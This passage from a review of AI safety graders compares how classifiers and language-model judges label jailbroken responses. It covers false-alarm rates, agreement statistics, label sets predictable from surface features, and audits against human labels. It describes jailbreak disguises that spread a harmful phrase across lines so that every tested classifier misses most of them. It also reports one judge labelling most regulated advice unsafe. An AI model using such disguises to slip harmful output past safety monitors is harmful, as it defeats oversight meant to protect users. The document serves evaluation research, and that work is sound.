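| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 1.30 | 0.39 | 24% |
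| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 1.50 | 0.40 | 23% |

PolyGuard and Llama Guard 4 caught almost the same share of unsafe responses, but PolyGuard flagged more than eight times as many of the safe ones. On three role-playing templates, which produced 734 unsafe responses and 5,716 safe ones, it flagged between 98.66% and 99.95% of the safe responses. A classifier that flagged every response would look perfect to someone who checked only the unsafe ones, but only 11% of its flags would be correct. In a test with minimal edits, the same classifier would have a sensitivity (R) near zero, since its verdict would almost never change.

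PolyGuard may have been reacting to the request, since a role-playing prompt can look dangerous even when the model refuses it. An error in converting the classifier's output into a label could produce a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues do not test either explanation.

The table also shows that an average can be nearly correct even when many individual labels are wrong. YuFeng-XGuard missed more than a third of the unsafe responses, but its false alarms offset those misses, so the unsafe rate based on its labels would be 23%, close to the true 20%.

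All seven classifiers did badly on two disguises that spread a harmful phrase across the lines of a text. None caught more than 13.8% of the unsafe responses to one disguise or 26.4% of those to the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that scattering the phrase breaks up the local wording that classifiers rely on, but acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate this cause.

In 45 of 49 combinations of classifier and harm category, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels more often when the queries were disguised. This is weaker evidence of attack shift than it seems, because the share of unsafe answers also rose, from about 2% to about 20%. A program that always answered "safe" would therefore also disagree with the labels more often on the disguised queries. It would be 79.9% accurate on them, while the best classifier reached 83.6%.

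Language models, rather than people, assigned most of the reference labels. Three labelled each response, and a fourth reviewed it if they disagreed. Three safety experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits. If all three models missed the same harm, the wrong label would usually remain. Such errors could affect the comparison of the better classifiers, but they can't plausibly explain PolyGuard's false alarms, because nearly all of the 5,716 "safe" labels would have to be wrong.

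### Agreement by criterion, harm and language

Graders can also be compared with one another when there are no human labels. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six general-purpose models the same answers from GPT-4o mini and asked six yes-or-no questions about each. Of the 356 requests, 300 concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha:

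α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The table gives alpha for the English answers, with the percentage of matching verdicts in brackets.

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
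| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

Alpha can be low when nearly all the verdicts match. GPT-4o mini almost never refused a request for regulated advice, so the graders would have agreed on refusal most of the time by chance. A single strict grader can also push alpha below zero. If five graders labelled every answer safe and the sixth labelled every answer unsafe, 67% of paired verdicts would match and alpha would be about −0.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 came fairly close to this pattern, labelling most of the regulated advice unsafe with the explanation that a language model should not give it. The alpha of −0.04 therefore does not mean that all six graders applied different standards of safety, and without human labels it is impossible to tell whether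 Haiku or the others applied the better one.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that graders are more reliable on overt harm than on regulated advice. The type of response could explain much of this difference. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or gave standard disclaimers, but it answered nearly all of the others. Graders may agree more easily about a refusal than about financial advice.

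Language had a smaller effect. The researchers machine-translated the requests and answers into five languages. For violent subjects, alpha on safety was between 0.56 and 0.61 in English, French, Arabic and Farsi, but 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Alpha on refusal stayed between 0.89 and 0.93 in all six languages. For regulated advice, alpha on safety was near zero in every language, though the Farsi results are identical to the French ones, probably because of a copying error. Comparisons with human labels are more favourable for Hindi. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) measured agreement between its grader and native speakers on whether a response was safe, and reports a kappa of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi.

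The researchers also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi. The model rated one Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though the same warnings were missing. They found that the model detected suitable content more reliably than missing content. A grader with this weakness could miss the removal of the liver warning from the painkiller reply.

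### Labels that surface features can predict

High agreement with human labels is reassuring only if a grader cannot achieve it without responding to content. Chen and colleagues showed that this is not always true of public label sets by training predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short character sequences. They used five label sets, none of which is a dedicated safety set. Four consist of pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and the predictors did much better on some of these four than on others.

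| Label set | Source of the labels | Labels matched from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | how each pair was constructed | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | how each pair was constructed | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | how each pair was constructed | 54.7% |

The fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates single responses and has no comparable figure. Character sequences can also carry traces of words, so the predictors may have had access to slightly more than surface form.

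A test set that surface features can solve cannot reveal that a grader ignores content. Suppose the shorter response is correct in 95 of 100 pairs. A grader that always picks the shorter one scores 95%. If people also match the labels 95% of the time, a grader that reads both responses carefully has no room to score higher. The set contains too few pairs in which the better content is in the longer response. Chen and colleagues call the available room validation power:

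validation power = human agreement with the labels − best agreement from surface features.

They also tested a set that some of them had built earlier, in which the labels followed directly from how each text was generated. Surface features predicted 99.6% of the labels. A safety set could have the same fault if every harmful example came from a jailbroken model and every safe one from a model that refused.

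RewardBench's control for length reversed the usual bias instead of removing it. The control can't have covered every pair, since the preferred response is the longer one in 40.3% of them. RM-Bench, on which the predictors did worst, presents every pair in three levels of style, so style is a much less useful clue to the preferred response.

Chen and colleagues conclude that high agreement with human labels is not evidence of valid evaluation. This goes too far for the public sets. If surface features match 67% of the labels and a grader matches 85%, then on at least 18% of all pairs the grader is right and the surface predictor is wrong. On those pairs, the grader may be using a surface feature the predictor lacked, or it may be responding to content. The main results give no human agreement figures for these sets, so how well the sets can validate a grader is unknown. The surface rules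 also carried over poorly between sets in the only two comparisons that were possible.

### The case for human agreement

A grader stands in for human judgement, and only comparing the two directly tests how well it does so. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) describe expert human graders as the gold standard and advise developers to validate their graders against experts before using them. In their own RAND study, they used expert labels on four sets, including HarmBench, to compare five ways of prompting a grader. A single rubric reduced error the most and most consistently, while splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse. A test with minimal edits could have shown whether the grader was more sensitive with one prompt than another, but not which prompt brought its scores closest to an expert's on ordinary responses.

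Edit experiments also depend on people, because someone has to decide whether an edit changes the correct verdict. Edited examples may also not resemble real failures. Chen and colleagues changed single scientific sentences, so their test doesn't cover much of what goes wrong in jailbroken answers, such as partial compliance or garbled text. A researcher who tested only length, layout and tone would also have missed the classifiers' failure on harmful phrases spread across several lines.

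Human labels are also imperfect. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between the grader and human annotators and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. The grader agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the difference is uncertain with only 90 responses. Labels also depend on the instructions. During the audits for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers added a rule that a response counts as a refusal if it keeps the frame of a request without its content. They had already settled the first set of labels, and they note that the rule came after the fact. In the two later sets, a grader that counted such responses as compliance would have been wrong partly because of this rule.

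### Where audits and edits agree and clash

The two kinds of study agree most about responses whose appearance suggests a different label from their content. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, graders missed most of the small changes to what a sentence claimed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, classifiers did little better than chance once most of the plain refusals were gone. In both kinds of study, graders look more accurate on easy cases. Zhou and colleagues' keyword program correctly labelled 287 of 300 plain refusals, so a grader with little ability to recognise harm can score well in an audit with many refusals.

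Both also suggest that several graders can share a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the four classifiers agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. When three classifiers were all wrong about a response, the fourth was right at most 30% of the time in the reported results. A majority vote can't correct such errors. Some of these apparent errors may instead be mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label makes every correct grader look wrong. A panel can still reduce biases that its members don't share, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's did.

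Graders do not all err in the same direction. Added refusals and disclaimers mostly made graders call harmful responses safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* seems to show the opposite, since it found that 78% of flagged responses were harmless. But people in that audit labelled only flagged responses, so they could find the screening grader's false alarms but not its misses. Yang and colleagues' data include both kinds of error. Llama Guard 4 missed about 4,000 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 2,300 safe ones, whereas YuFeng-XGuard made more false alarms than misses.

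The disagreement over how serious the problem is may be harder to settle. Several graders hardly changed their verdicts when Zhou and colleagues added text to clear refusals and clearly harmful answers, yet the classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were often wrong about unedited responses. The two studies used mostly different graders, and the second used older ones. A grader that is steady on clear cases can also do poorly on borderline ones. To find out what misleads a grader on borderline cases, a researcher could take harmless responses it wrongly flagged, remove one suspected feature at a time, such as the blunt tone or the numbered steps, and have people check that each edited version is still harmless.
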